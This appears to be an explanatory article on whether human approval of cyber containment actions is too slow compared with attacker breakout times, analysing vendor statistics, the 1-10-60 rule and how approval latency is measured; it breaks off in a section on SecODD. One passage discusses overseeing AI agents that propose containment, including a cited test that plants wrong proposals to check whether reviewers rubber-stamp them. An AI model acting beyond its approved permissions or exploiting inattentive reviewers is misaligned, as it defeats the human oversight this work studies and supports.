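# Human approval delay and attacker breakout time in cyber containment decisions

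## What containment approval is and why it is said to be too slow

In computer security, containment is any action that stops an intruder from spreading, such as cutting a laptop off from the network, locking an account or blocking traffic to a network segment. Many organisations do not let software or a junior analyst take such a step alone. They use an approval checkpoint, where the proposed action waits until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The checkpoint is meant to prevent wrongful containment, which is cutting off a legitimate machine because someone mistook harmless activity for an attack. Wrongful containment can disrupt the organisation's own operations, such as payroll.

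Critics of human approval say it takes too long. CrowdStrike (2026), a large security vendor, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first system they compromised to another. If a manager approves isolating a machine after 40 minutes, the intruder may already have reached another system, and isolating the first may do little good.

The security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors the organisation's systems, investigates alerts and starts the response. Its main tool is endpoint detection software, a program on each laptop and server that records what runs there, raises an alert when the pattern resembles an attack, and accepts commands from a central console. One command is machine isolation, which leaves the machine switched on but cuts its connections to the rest of the network and, if the team chooses, to the internet. In an account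 lockout, the team disables the account, ends its open sessions and changes its password.

Isolating a compromised machine is often not enough to stop an intruder, as Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, explains in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026). When someone logs on to a Windows machine remotely, the machine may keep a hash of the password (a scrambled form of it) in memory, and many systems accept the hash in place of the password. An intruder who has copied an administrator's hash can continue from another machine while the SOC is still wiping the first.

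### One intrusion, with clock times

Akira is a ransomware operation whose affiliates break into companies, copy their data, encrypt their systems and demand payment. In the summer of 2025, they were using previously stolen passwords to log in through SonicWall VPN devices, which staff use to reach an office network from outside. According to Arctic Wolf's *September 2025 Update on Aggressive Ongoing Akira Ransomware Campaign* (2025), dozens of these intrusions went from login to encryption in under four hours, some in 55 minutes. Help Net Security's *Akira ransomware* (2025) reports that between those two steps, the intruders scan the network, move to other machines by remote desktop, find a domain controller (the server that checks logins for a whole Windows network), reach the virtual machines and backups, and create new accounts.

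*Inside Akira’s SonicWall Campaign* (Lim, 2025) reconstructs an intrusion on 20 August 2025 at an American customer of the security company Darktrace. The intrusion was probably part of this campaign.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since first scan |
|---|---|---|
| 05:10 | A desktop computer starts scanning the network | 0 |
| Soon after | The same desktop connects to two domain controllers and to the host that runs the virtual machines | not given |
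| 06:26 | The desktop fetches a certificate from a domain controller, a step towards extracting password hashes | 76 |
| 06:44 | A domain controller contacts a file-hosting site; the virtual-machine host then downloads a suspicious program | 94 |
| 07:00 | About 2 GB of data starts to leave the network | 110 |
| 08:05 | Analysts quarantine the suspected machines | 175 |

By Lim's account, the attack went no further. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024, updated November 2025), an advisory, describes how it would normally have ended. The encryptor locks the files and deletes the shadow copies Windows could use to restore them. Akira affiliates also uninstall endpoint detection software, according to the advisory, and defenders then lose their usual way to isolate the machine.

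The defenders' process starts with an alert, triggered here by the scan at 05:10 or by something after it. An analyst then investigates. Administrators routinely manage domain controllers remotely, so the analyst has to find out whether the activity came from an administrator. If the organisation has a checkpoint, the analyst next sends an approval request that names the machines and the action, and the authorised person decides. Approval latency is only the time between that request and that decision. In the execution stage, the console sends the isolation command. Finally, the defenders verify that the machines are off the network and that the intruder has no other way in. In this case, the desktop had used at least 15 different credentials, and quarantining it alone would have left all of them usable.

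Time to contain is the sum of these stages, so a high total does not by itself show that approval was slow. In Lim's case, Darktrace's analysts quarantined the machines before telling the customer, so the 175 minutes seem to include no wait for the customer's approval. Lim does not say when an alert reached an analyst or when Darktrace's software applied the automatic blocks she also describes, so her account does not show how long each stage took.

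Whether 175 minutes was too slow also depends on which of the intruder's steps the quarantine had to precede. It came long after the intruder reached the domain controllers and about an hour after data began to leave, but before any encryption.

### Where the person stands

An organisation can have a person approve containment beforehand, supervise it as it runs, or review it afterwards. Much of the difference is in what happens when nobody responds. If containment needs prior approval, the intruder carries on until someone gives it. Under supervision, the software acts at once, and the containment stands unless the person watching interrupts it. Under later review, the software has already acted, and the reviewer reconnects the machine if the alarm was false and corrects the rule that caused it.

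Supervision and later review both depend on pre-authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a defined containment action. Darktrace lets customers limit that permission to certain hours, devices or events. It claims that many organisations start with human confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks.

*Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response* (Heinemeyer, 2019) gives an example of the damage an attack can do when nobody approves a recommended block. A Darktrace customer was running the company's response software in Human Confirmation Mode, in which the software only recommends actions. When a device downloaded a suspicious program, the software recommended blocking the server it came from, and when the device contacted that server again, it recommended blocking all of the device's outgoing traffic. The device then made more than 160,000 failed connections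 inside the network and was inactive for four days. When it became active again, it sent files to 38 other machines and compromised 28 of them. The software recommended one block at 08:03 and a stricter one at 08:43. Nobody approved them, and at least 40 devices eventually encrypted files.

Heinemeyer works for the vendor and is arguing for the automatic mode, which nobody ran against this attack. Even taken at face value, the account is odd evidence that people are too slow. The attack lasted five days, so an approver who took several hours over the early recommendations would probably still have been in time. The customer's problem was that nobody approved them at all.

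The proposal may now come from a language-model agent, software in which a large language model chooses the steps and calls the tools. When an alert arrives, the agent can look up the device, pull its recent log-ins and connections, check outside addresses against threat reports, write a summary and recommend an action. Its permissions determine whether it then calls the isolation tool itself or requests approval. In a sample prompt from Darktrace, an assistant presents open alerts one at a time, each with a summary and a suggested response for the analyst to confirm.

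VentureBeat describes a common arrangement called "bounded autonomy," in which agents sort and enrich alerts and people approve containment when severity is high. This shortens the investigation but not the wait for approval. Hutchins estimates on MalwareTech that current models would still need between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes to triage attack data the length of his article.

### Breakout time and the 1-10-60 rule

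The deadline in this debate comes largely from CrowdStrike. In the early 2010s, security firms mostly published dwell time, the time from the start of an intrusion to its detection. It often ran to hundreds of days and, according to CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), gave defenders little practical guidance. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report Reveals The Biggest Cyber Crime and Targeted Intrusion Trends* (2018) put forward breakout time instead, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised system to others in the network. The average for 2017 was one hour and 58 minutes. According to a CrowdStrike post from the same year, the first machine an intruder compromises is almost never the one he needs, so a team that catches him there faces a small incident rather than a breach.

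CrowdStrike introduced the 1-10-60 rule with the new metric. In the 2018 wording, a good team detects an intrusion in under a minute, understands it in under 10 and ejects the intruder in under an hour. *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) calls the second and third steps "investigate" and "remediate". By 2021 the company specified that a human analyst should assess the activity within 10 minutes and that the team should "isolate or remediate" within 60. Isolating a machine takes one command, while ejecting an intruder may mean changing every password he has touched. No version sets aside time for approval, which has to fit within the hour. CrowdStrike's *How to Contain an Incident* matches the steps to the company's own console, with a dashboard of new detections for the first minute, process and file details for the next ten, and then network containment of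 the machine.

Even a team that used all the time allowed by each of the three limits, one after another, would finish in 71 minutes, well inside the 2017 average. That average then rose to about four and a half hours for 2018 and nine hours for 2019, which CrowdStrike attributes largely to an influx of less skilled criminals. It fell to two and a half hours in the first part of 2021. Some groups were much faster than these averages. Russian state intruders needed just under 19 minutes, and CrowdStrike was already warning in 2019 that an hour to remediate might be too long against them. The rule was therefore too slow for the best intruders almost from the start, and ordinary criminals have since become faster.

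Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* compares the 29-minute average breakout time with the 60-minute limit and treats manual intervention as more or less obsolete. In 2021, CrowdStrike objected to a similar reading of the rule that sets this limit, after rivals cited the rule as proof that CrowdStrike's products waited for people. The company replied that its software blocks ordinary malware without human intervention. The rule was meant for intruders at a keyboard who use legitimate tools and stolen log-ins, and CrowdStrike did want an analyst to look at those cases.

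### The speed argument in five premises

In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, Badlani and Bansal (2026), writing from the security teams at Figma and Webflow, define "decision latency" as the time between an alert and an authorised action, including triage, context gathering, severity assessment, escalation and approval. They argue that when an attacker can finish a whole cycle of moves before the defender decides, the defender has already lost, and better detection will not help.

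As an argument for removing a particular checkpoint, this needs five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Attackers spread within T minutes of getting in. Incident data on breakout times bear on this, provided that the intrusions behind the averages resemble the ones a given organisation faces.
2. An alert arrives early enough to matter. The evidence is detection times, and incident reports that give the hour of the first alert as well as the hour of entry.
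3. Approval adds a delay that pushes containment past T. Only measurements that record the request and the decision separately from investigation and execution can show this.
4. The harm after T exceeds the harm of wrongful containment. This is a matter for decision models and simulations, fed with false-alarm rates and with reports of containment that came too late or hit the wrong machine.
5. No faster form of approval would do. Experiments and working systems can test the alternatives, for instance an approver on call around the clock, or a brief isolation that lapses unless someone confirms it.

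If all five hold, the checkpoint should go.

The claim about approval delay is narrower than it sounds. Let A be the minutes from entry to alert, I the investigation, P the approval latency and E the execution. Removing the checkpoint changes whether the team meets the deadline only when

A + I + E < T ≤ A + I + P + E.

In a hypothetical case, T is 29 minutes, the alert comes at minute 5, investigation takes 10 minutes and execution takes 1. Without sign-off, containment happens at minute 16, so an approver who answers in under 13 minutes still allows containment before breakout. If the alert instead comes at minute 40, the intruder has already broken out. Removing the approval step cannot prevent that, though it might still save the backups. Badlani and Bansal give no separate figure for P. Their decision latency combines I and P, so a team could score badly on it even if its approver answers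 in seconds.

Hutchins argues on MalwareTech that "machine speed" is marketing, that few hands-on intruders use generative AI, and that the worst delay comes after the SOC raises the alarm, while the rest of the organisation works out what to do. If remediation takes 30 minutes and breakout takes 29, a human attacker breaks out before remediation finishes, even if the SOC responds in milliseconds. He would put most of the effort into prevention, leaving fewer passwords to steal and fewer machines that can connect to one another. But some of the delay he describes is effectively an approval checkpoint, because other departments deliberate before anyone acts.

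The two sides' views on the checkpoint differ from what their titles suggest. Hutchins wants alerts that are rarely false, such as those for credential dumping, to trigger an immediate quarantine of the machine and a lock on the account, using ordinary rules that nearly all endpoint detection software already has. Badlani and Bansal sort actions by how hard they are to undo, and would keep a person in charge of isolating production hosts. The fourth premise is much easier to accept for his example, an employee who loses a few minutes of work on a laptop, than for theirs, a server whose isolation the business may not be able to reverse.

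## What incident data say about attacker speed

The first premise of the speed argument depends on T, the time attackers take to spread. One possible value is 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average for 2025. But CrowdStrike also recorded a breakout in 27 seconds that year, and other security firms published intervals ranging from seconds to weeks.

ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026), from a company that sells a security operations platform, gives an average breakout time of 34 minutes and a fastest time of four minutes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google Cloud's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median dwell time of 14 days and a median hand-off time of 22 seconds. Hand-off time runs from one criminal group's initial access to the transfer of that access to a second group. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases and reports how soon intruders went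 after Active Directory, the central directory of accounts and permissions in a Windows network. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures the time from entry to data theft, and Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) measures the time from entry to ransomware deployment.

| Source | What it measures | 2025 figure | Statistic | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
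| CrowdStrike | Initial access to lateral movement, criminal intruders only | 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds | Mean; minimum | No number in the announcement |
| ReliaQuest | Initial compromise to lateral movement | 34 minutes; fastest 4 minutes | Mean; minimum | Thousands of incidents |
| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Initial access to hand-off | 22 seconds | Median | Investigations that involved a hand-off |
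| Kutscher (Mandiant) | Start of intrusion to detection | 14 days | Median | Over 500,000 hours of investigations |
| Sophos | Initial access to an attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours | Median | 661 cases |
| Sophos | Start of intrusion to detection | 3 days | Median | 661 cases |
| Sophos | Ransomware deployment by local time | 88% outside business hours | Share | Ransomware cases among the 661 |
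| Palo Alto Networks | Initial access to data theft | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter | Over 750 incidents |
| Huntress | Initial access to ransomware deployment | 20 hours | Mean | Ransomware incidents among its customers |

### Different clocks and different victims

An intruder can pass several of these marks hours apart in a single attack, so an average of the figures from Sophos, Palo Alto Networks and Huntress would not describe any real interval. For the intrusion that Lim reconstructed for Darktrace, counting from the first scan, Sophos would probably record minutes, Palo Alto Networks nearly two hours, and Huntress nothing, because the intruder never encrypted any data.

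Mandiant's 22-second figure is the easiest to misread because it measures the handoff from one attacker group to another, not movement to another machine. The first group gets a foothold with a simple method, such as a malicious advertisement or a ClickFix page, which uses a fake error to trick the victim into running a command. In 2022, the median gap before a second group took over was more than eight hours. According to Kutscher, the first group now increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware or tunnel during the initial infection. In those cases, the 22 seconds is roughly the time one program needs to download another onto the same computer.

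Hand-offs are also uncommon. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports them in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. They matter more for ransomware, where attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of Mandiant's cases. Help Net Security also describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the first infection, with the well-known malware downloader FAKEUPDATES, and the second group's first hands-on activity. The second group then destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. If the downloader had set off an alert, the defenders would have had about an hour to investigate it and get approval.

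Huntress sees longer pauses between initial access and follow-up activity, and takes them as a sign of slower hand-offs. Huntress and Mandiant could both be right, since malware that arrives within seconds may then sit idle for hours while the second group works through other victims. In Huntress' cases, most ClickFix operations led to an immediate hand-off, but a variant with a fake CAPTCHA often had a delay of six to 16 hours, which would give a broker time to check the access and sell it.

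The firms also see different attackers and victims. CrowdStrike's average covers only criminals. Mandiant's dwell time also includes spies and North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities, and both groups had a median of 122 days. At Sophos, 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. About 69% came from its managed detection and response (MDR) customers, whose networks it already watches, and their median dwell time was two days. The median for cases handled by its incident responders was five days.

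A change in the mix of cases can move the overall median even when nobody has become faster. A year earlier, Sophos' median dwell time fell from four days to two because the company had added its MDR cases, SecurityBrief UK reported. Sophos now reports a median of three days and calls it a decrease, perhaps because it recalculated the earlier figure after adding cases from Secureworks, which it bought in 2025.

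### What "65% faster" means

CrowdStrike (2026) describes the 29-minute average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024. This implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes (29 × 1.65), so the time attackers needed fell by about 40%, not 65%.

Other vendors calculate the change differently. ReliaQuest's 29% is a reduction in time, from 48 minutes to 34. *Speed Wins When Identity Fails* (Feminella and Keyes, 2026), ReliaQuest's summary of its report, describes the fall in the fastest breakout time from 27 minutes to four as an "85% acceleration", also a reduction in time. By CrowdStrike's method, it would be a 575% increase in speed. The table puts the changes on one scale, using SecurityBrief UK's figure of 11 hours for the earlier Sophos median.

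| Interval | 2024 or previous report | 2025 | Vendor's description | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, average breakout | About 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 65% increase in speed | −40% |
| ReliaQuest, average breakout | 48 minutes | 34 minutes | 29% drop | −29% |
| Feminella and Keyes, fastest breakout | 27 minutes | 4 minutes | 85% acceleration | −85% |
| Sophos, median time to Active Directory | 11 hours | 3.4 hours | Sped up by 70% | −69% |
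| Palo Alto Networks, data theft in the fastest quarter | 285 minutes | 72 minutes | 4X faster | −75% |
| Huntress, average time to ransomware | 17 hours | 20 hours | Increase | +18% |

CrowdStrike's and ReliaQuest's figures agree fairly well once their percentages are calculated the same way. Both companies measure nearly the same interval, presumably in different sets of customers, and both found that it fell from about 48 minutes to about half an hour. This supports the first premise reasonably well, at least for criminal intrusions that reach a second machine.

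The record times deserve less weight because a company that watches more intrusions will tend to see a shorter minimum, and a single unusual attack can set it. A breakout in 27 seconds rules out human approval. It also leaves little or no time for a language-model agent, which needs at least 20 seconds for triage by Hutchins' estimate, so only a rule that fires immediately would have a chance of containing the attack in time.

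Palo Alto Networks' 72-minute figure also applies only to the fastest intrusions. The company's post says that attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", but the press release, published in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), specifies the fastest 25% of intrusions. If 72 minutes is the slowest time in that group, the other 75% took longer.

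### Intrusions that defenders stopped first

An intrusion that defenders stop on the first machine has no breakout time, so average breakout times exclude such intrusions. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no sample size and doesn't mention any correction for the missing cases. ReliaQuest's definition also excludes them.

Containment can make the published mean breakout time much shorter even when attackers are no faster. Suppose four intruders would need 10, 30, 60 and 180 minutes to break out if nobody interfered, a mean of 70 minutes. If the defenders contain every intrusion at minute 45, only the first two intruders break out, and the published mean is 20 minutes.

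Leaving out intrusions that were stopped before breakout makes attackers look faster than they are, and the distortion tends to grow as defenders improve. Better defence could therefore explain some of the fall in reported breakout time from 48 minutes to 29. Nobody outside the vendors can work out how much without knowing the number of stopped intrusions and how long each one lasted. With that data, a statistician could treat stopped intrusions like patients who leave a medical trial early, counting each as an intrusion that would have taken at least that long to break out.

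Selection can also make attackers look slower than they are, because the data omit fast attacks that endpoint software stops, such as a worm blocked in its first second. Some attackers don't need to break out, because the data they want is on the first system they reach or in an online service. CrowdStrike mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry, and Palo Alto Networks found attackers using third-party online applications in 23% of its incidents. Isolating a laptop before breakout wouldn't necessarily protect such data.

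Even an unbiased mean breakout time would be the wrong basis for deciding whether to keep a checkpoint. Suppose removing the checkpoint moves containment from minute 30 to minute 16. This helps only against intruders who break out between those times. If ten intruders all break out at minute 29, removing the checkpoint stops all ten. If nine break out at minute 5 and the tenth at minute 245, removing it stops no additional intruders, although the mean is 29 minutes in both cases. CrowdStrike's and ReliaQuest's headline figures don't distinguish between these cases.

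### The clock starts before the alert

Hutchins points out on MalwareTech that breakout time starts when the intruder gets in, so a team has the full 29 minutes against the average attacker only if the alert comes at that moment. Detection often comes much later.

In Sophos' cases, data theft came 78.83 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before anyone detected it. Slow approval can't explain the theft in an intrusion that follows this timeline, because nobody knew about the intruder and so nobody could have requested approval before the data left. Approval delay could still affect what happens after the theft. Some of Sophos' data-theft cases are ransomware attacks in which defenders blocked the encryption after the intruders had already copied the data.

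Help Net Security reports that, in Mandiant's data, organisations that found an intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those that heard about it from outsiders took a median of 25 days. Only 52% found it themselves. In Sophos's data, the time between an attempt on Active Directory and detection grew by 16% in a year when attackers were making that attempt much sooner.

Huntress reproduces the timeline of an Akira attack on 25 November 2025. Someone logged in as Administrator at 10:33 from an address inside the network, so the intruder had probably got in earlier. At 12:31, Windows Defender, the built-in antivirus program, detected ransomware running, and Huntress then isolated the affected machines in bulk. The detection came at least 118 minutes after entry, four times CrowdStrike's average breakout time, and the intruder was already on several machines. It was far too late to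 prevent a breakout, but waiting for approval would probably still have let the ransomware encrypt more files.

In these reports, "detection" may mean the moment when a person recognised the attack, which can be long after the first automatic alert. Palo Alto Networks says that in many cases the evidence was already in the logs while the team was still piecing it together from separate systems. Hutchins thinks the most common failure is an alert that fired but that nobody acted on in time. A dwell time of three days could therefore include two days when an alert sat in a queue. That would be a delay in investigation, which faster approval wouldn't shorten.

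### Hours to encryption, often at night

For many victims, the most important deadline is encryption. Huntress (2026), which drew on data from more than four million machines at over 230,000 organisations, found that the average time from entry to ransomware rose from 17 hours to 20 in 2025. It says criminals now choose to spend longer finding and copying data for extortion because more victims can restore their systems from backups. The copying often happens in the last six hours of the attack. A 40-minute approval delay takes up about 3% of a 20-hour attack.

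Some attacks are much shorter than the average. Akira was the group Huntress saw most often, and in Arctic Wolf's Akira cases from the summer of 2025, attackers sometimes went from login to encryption in 55 minutes.

Huntress also reports something closer to a distribution, and it measures time from a more useful point, when the intruder installs a tool that could itself set off an alert. In 25% of incidents, ransomware activity began within an hour of the installation of a remote access trojan, malware that lets the intruder control the machine. With legitimate remote-support programs, the time depends on the product. Half of the ransomware activity that followed abuse of RustDesk came within the first hour, whereas defenders usually had between 18 and 32 hours after abuse of ScreenConnect or SimpleHelp.

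A SOC could use such figures to set different rules for different alerts. It might isolate a machine at once when it finds a trojan, but ask a person first about ScreenConnect, which the company's own IT staff may have installed. But the shares have the same flaw as breakout times. They describe installations that led to ransomware activity, so they leave out cases where someone isolated the machine in time or nothing followed.

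Sophos found that criminals deployed 88% of ransomware outside business hours. Elsewhere in its report, it defines normal working hours as 8am to 6pm from Monday to Friday, which is 50 of the week's 168 hours. If the 88% uses the same definition, attackers who ignored the clock would still have deployed about 70% of it outside those hours. The share for data theft was 79%, not far above that. Sophos' clearest sign that attackers prefer the night is in a larger set of attacks since 2023, where 37% took place between 11pm and 3am, a sixth of the day.

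An approver who is available only in working hours would be absent for about seven in eight ransomware deployments, but might be available for the first alert. For example, a 20-hour attack that ends at 2am began at 6am the previous day. If that day was a weekday, the attack ran through a whole working day before the encryption started.

### Whether AI is making attackers faster

How long a checkpoint rule will last depends on why attackers got faster. If generative AI brought the average down to 29 minutes, T should keep falling as the models improve, but better log-in security could push it back up if the cause was stolen administrator passwords.

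CrowdStrike attributes attackers' speed to AI, and Adam Meyers, its head of counter adversary operations, says that AI is compressing the time between intent and execution. Most of the evidence in the company's announcement isn't about breakout speed, however. The 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled" adversaries is an increase in the number of attacks. A North Korean group used AI to create personas for its fake workers, which helps it gain access but has little to do with breakout. The most relevant example is Punk Spider, a criminal group that used AI-generated scripts to speed up the theft of passwords from compromised machines, a common step before lateral movement. The announcement doesn't compare the breakout times of groups that use AI with those of groups that don't.

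ReliaQuest also says that AI speeds up attacks, but its explanation relies more on the privileges attackers already hold. Feminella and Keyes write that in 47% of incidents the attackers had obtained high privileges before they entered the network. An intruder who arrives with an administrator's account can skip the slow work of getting one. That doesn't require AI, although AI may have helped write the message that fooled the administrator.

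On MalwareTech, Hutchins disagrees with CrowdStrike about AI's role in the decline in average breakout time. CrowdStrike's own graph shows that the average was already falling in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and he has seen little evidence that AI caused the rest of the decline. He thinks criminals could have used an ordinary Python script to automate most of the steps between compromising the first machine and taking over the whole network, but didn't bother because they were succeeding without it.

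## How approval delay is measured

The third premise of the speed argument is that approval pushes containment past T. Testing this requires a figure for the approval latency, P, because the average breakout time of 29 minutes can't show on its own whether a security team's approval checkpoint is too slow. Vendors and researchers publish many response times, but nearly all of these measurements either stop before anyone requests approval or combine the wait with other work.

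### The standard response times

Four averages are common. The table gives their usual start and end events.

| Metric | Clock starts | Clock stops | Where approval latency falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to detect | The intrusion begins | An alert fires, or someone recognises the attack | Outside, since nobody has asked yet |
| Mean time to acknowledge | An alert fires | An analyst takes it on | Outside, for the same reason |
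| Mean time to contain | Detection | Containment is complete | Inside, with investigation and execution |
| Mean time to remediate | Detection | The intruder is out and systems work normally | Inside, with all the repair work |

One team might investigate for 35 minutes and wait 3 minutes for approval, while another investigates for 3 minutes and waits 35. Both would report the same time to contain, 38 minutes, although only the second has an approval problem.

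The start events also vary. Sophos' median dwell time of three days runs from the start of the intrusion. ReliaQuest advertises a mean time to detect of under 30 seconds, presumably counted from when a suspicious event appears in the data, which can be days after the intrusion starts.

Rapid7's *What Is Mean-Time-to-Contain (MTTC)?* measures time to contain from detection, while VERIS, a common format for recording security incidents, measures it from the initial compromise. Containment time in VERIS records should therefore never be shorter than discovery time, but *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) found many incidents where it was. People filling in the form had probably entered the time their organisation spent recovering. One of the 258 entries gave a containment time of ten years, which alone would have added 14 days to the mean. The published mean of about 10.5 days must therefore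 exclude it.

### Timestamps that would isolate approval

A SOC could separate the wait from everything else by recording eight times for each containment it proposes:

1. The alert fires.
2. An analyst or agent starts work on it.
3. The analyst or agent sends the approval request.
4. The request reaches someone with the authority to decide.
5. That person opens it.
6. That person approves, rejects or changes the action.
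7. The console sends the command.
8. The console confirms that the machine is isolated or the account locked.

Approval latency is the interval between the third and sixth times. The fourth and fifth times show why it was long. If the request took an hour to reach anyone, the organisation needs a better on-call rota. If the approver opened it immediately but took an hour to decide, it probably lacked information the approver needed. The log also has to include requests that nobody answered, which have no sixth time.

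Even an accurate P would not exactly equal the time saved by removing the checkpoint. An analyst who expects a sceptical approver may spend 20 extra minutes collecting proof before asking, and those minutes are logged as investigation. Conversely, an approver may spend ten minutes finding out whether the machine runs payroll, which a careful analyst acting alone would have needed to do anyway. A controlled test would require sign-off for a random half of the cases in one workflow, with the same tools and the same kinds of alert.

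A short approval latency can also be a bad sign, because a median of two seconds might mean that the approver clicks "approve" without reading. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which covers AI agents in banks and similar firms, therefore lists approval latency as evidence alongside the rates at which reviewers edit and reject proposals. If approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than it is configured to be. The paper also proposes a test in which the organisation plants harmless but wrong proposals, blocks them from taking effect, and checks whether reviewers notice. For containment, a SOC could plant a request to isolate the wrong laptop.

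### ReliaQuest's 4 minutes and 16 hours

ReliaQuest (2026) reports that containment takes four minutes with AI and automation and 16 hours without them. This looks like a measurement of the time people add. ReliaQuest's releases for the two previous years made similar comparisons.

| Year of data | What ReliaQuest compares | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mean time to respond | 2.3 days | 58 minutes with some; 7 minutes or less with full automation |
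| 2024 | Mean time to contain | 6.3 hours | "As little as" 3 minutes |
| 2025 | Time to contain | 16 hours, mean or maximum | 4 minutes on average |

ReliaQuest describes the 16 hours inconsistently. The body of its 2026 release gives "up to 16 hours", which is a maximum, but in the same release Mike McPherson, a senior vice president, puts manual response at "16 hours on average". In the copy on Business Wire, ReliaQuest's *Threat Actors Achieve Lateral Movement in as Little as 4 Minutes* (2026), his sentence reads "up to 16 hours on average", which might mean the highest of several averages, such as the average at the slowest customer. These wordings don't establish 16 hours as a mean.

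If it is a maximum, ReliaQuest is comparing an average automated case with the worst manual one. The 2024 comparison probably sets the best customer's automated result against what appears to be an ordinary mean for cases without automation. ReliaQuest's *Speed of cyber-attacks increased in 2024* gives customers' mean time to contain as "as little as 3 minutes", against 6.3 hours without automation. *From Data to Defense* (Bromley, Evans and Keyes, 2025) similarly gives "as low as 3 minutes".

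If both manual figures are means, manual containment took two and a half times as long in 2025 as in 2024. A change in the cases analysts handled is a more plausible explanation than analysts slowing down that much in a year, because companies tend to automate the simple cases first. Suppose people handle 100 incidents in the first year, of which 80 are simple and take two hours each and 20 are hard and take 23.5 hours each. The mean is 6.3 hours. The next year, software takes over 69 of the simple ones. The mean for the 31 incidents left to people rises to 15.9 hours, even though simple and hard incidents each take as long as before.

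The mix of customers may also have changed, since those still without automation in 2025 could be the ones with the fewest staff. ReliaQuest's releases don't break down either group, so the two can't be compared like for like. If 16 hours is a maximum, there may have been no rise.

The 2023 figures make the manual times look even less stable. ReliaQuest's *AI and automation have helped organizations respond to security incidents* (2024) gives 2.3 days for customers using "traditional approaches", almost nine times the 6.3 hours of the following year. Part of the difference may come from the metric, since time to respond and time to contain can end at different events. ReliaQuest also describes the drop to 58 minutes as a decrease "from 2022", so the two groups of customers may come from different years.

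The comparison is between whole workflows, whatever the 16 hours covers. ReliaQuest attributes containment in under five minutes to automating detection, investigation and response together, which its website describes as "Autonomous. No human triage required". Forrester's *Total Economic Impact*, a study of ReliaQuest's platform, reports a six-minute mean time to contain for a composite customer that also spent almost 90% less time investigating alerts. In the notation used earlier, the manual and automated workflows have different values of I, P and E, and ReliaQuest publishes only totals.

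The total allows a rough check on how much approval could matter. If a customer kept the automated workflow and added an approver who took ten minutes, containment would take 14 minutes, which preserves 99% of the time saved. Ten minutes can't account for much of a 16-hour process, though the delay would matter against an intruder who broke out between minutes 4 and 14.

ReliaQuest's 2023 figures suggest the same. Customers with only "some level" of automation got more than 98% of the reduction that fully automated customers got. ReliaQuest doesn't say how many of the partly automated customers kept a sign-off. But it complains elsewhere that playbooks, a scripted form of automation, still depend on "human follow-through", so people were presumably still involved in many of these workflows.

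Containment in four minutes does not necessarily stop an attacker who breaks out in four minutes, although McPherson's comparison with breakout times might suggest that it does. Breakout time is counted from initial access, whereas a ReliaQuest brochure counts its five-minute containment time from detection.

### Ten approval requests

Suppose a SOC has logged ten approval requests, all concerning real intrusions. Approvers answered nine of them after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 95 minutes, and the tenth is still open at 480 minutes.

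The median wait is 5.5 minutes. The mean is 15.3 minutes for the nine answered requests, and at least 61.8 minutes with the unanswered tenth included. Neither mean resembles any of the ten waits, since eight lasted 12 minutes or less and the other two lasted more than an hour and a half.

Software that records only decided requests would report the 15.3 minutes. It would have recorded nothing for the Darktrace customer in Heinemeyer's account, where nobody approved the recommended blocks. Leaving unanswered requests out of approval times makes approvers look faster, just as leaving stopped intrusions out of breakout times makes attackers look faster. Both errors can be corrected by counting an unfinished case as lasting at least as long as it was observed, so the open request counts as a wait of at least 480 minutes.

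Eight of the ten requests got an answer within 29 minutes. The approver has less time than that, but all eight answers also came within the 13 minutes he has in the earlier hypothetical case.

Suppose the SOC buys a tool that halves the eight quick waits, perhaps by writing clearer requests. The median falls to 2.75 minutes, but the number of requests answered in time stays at eight. If the SOC instead finds a second approver who picks up the two slow requests within 12 minutes, the median barely changes but all ten are answered in time. Removing the checkpoint would also contain all ten in time, but the SOC would lose a person's judgement on the eight requests where the wait did no harm.

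The slow requests matter even more if they came at night. Most approval requests probably arrive during the day, when staff are setting off false alarms, while criminals deploy 88% of ransomware outside business hours. This SOC's log shows that it answered 80% of requests in time. But if the eight quick answers all came in business hours and the two slow ones at night, and the SOC always performs like that, it would answer only 12% of ransomware requests in time if they arrived at the same hours as the deployments. That is a worst case, because the first alert in a long attack may come in the afternoon. Separate figures for day and night would reveal this problem, which a mean over all requests hides.

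### Override latency in SecODD

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes logging something close to this. It adapts the operational design domain, a term from self-driving car regulation for the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. The version for security software specifies which assets the software may act on, when, with what kinds of data and by what actions. In the paper's example, the software may isolate a non-production machine without approval but needs two approvals to act on production accounts.

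The central quantity is the probability that a qualified person can step in before a time limit τ:

P_int(s, t) = Pr(qualified override within τ | s, t)

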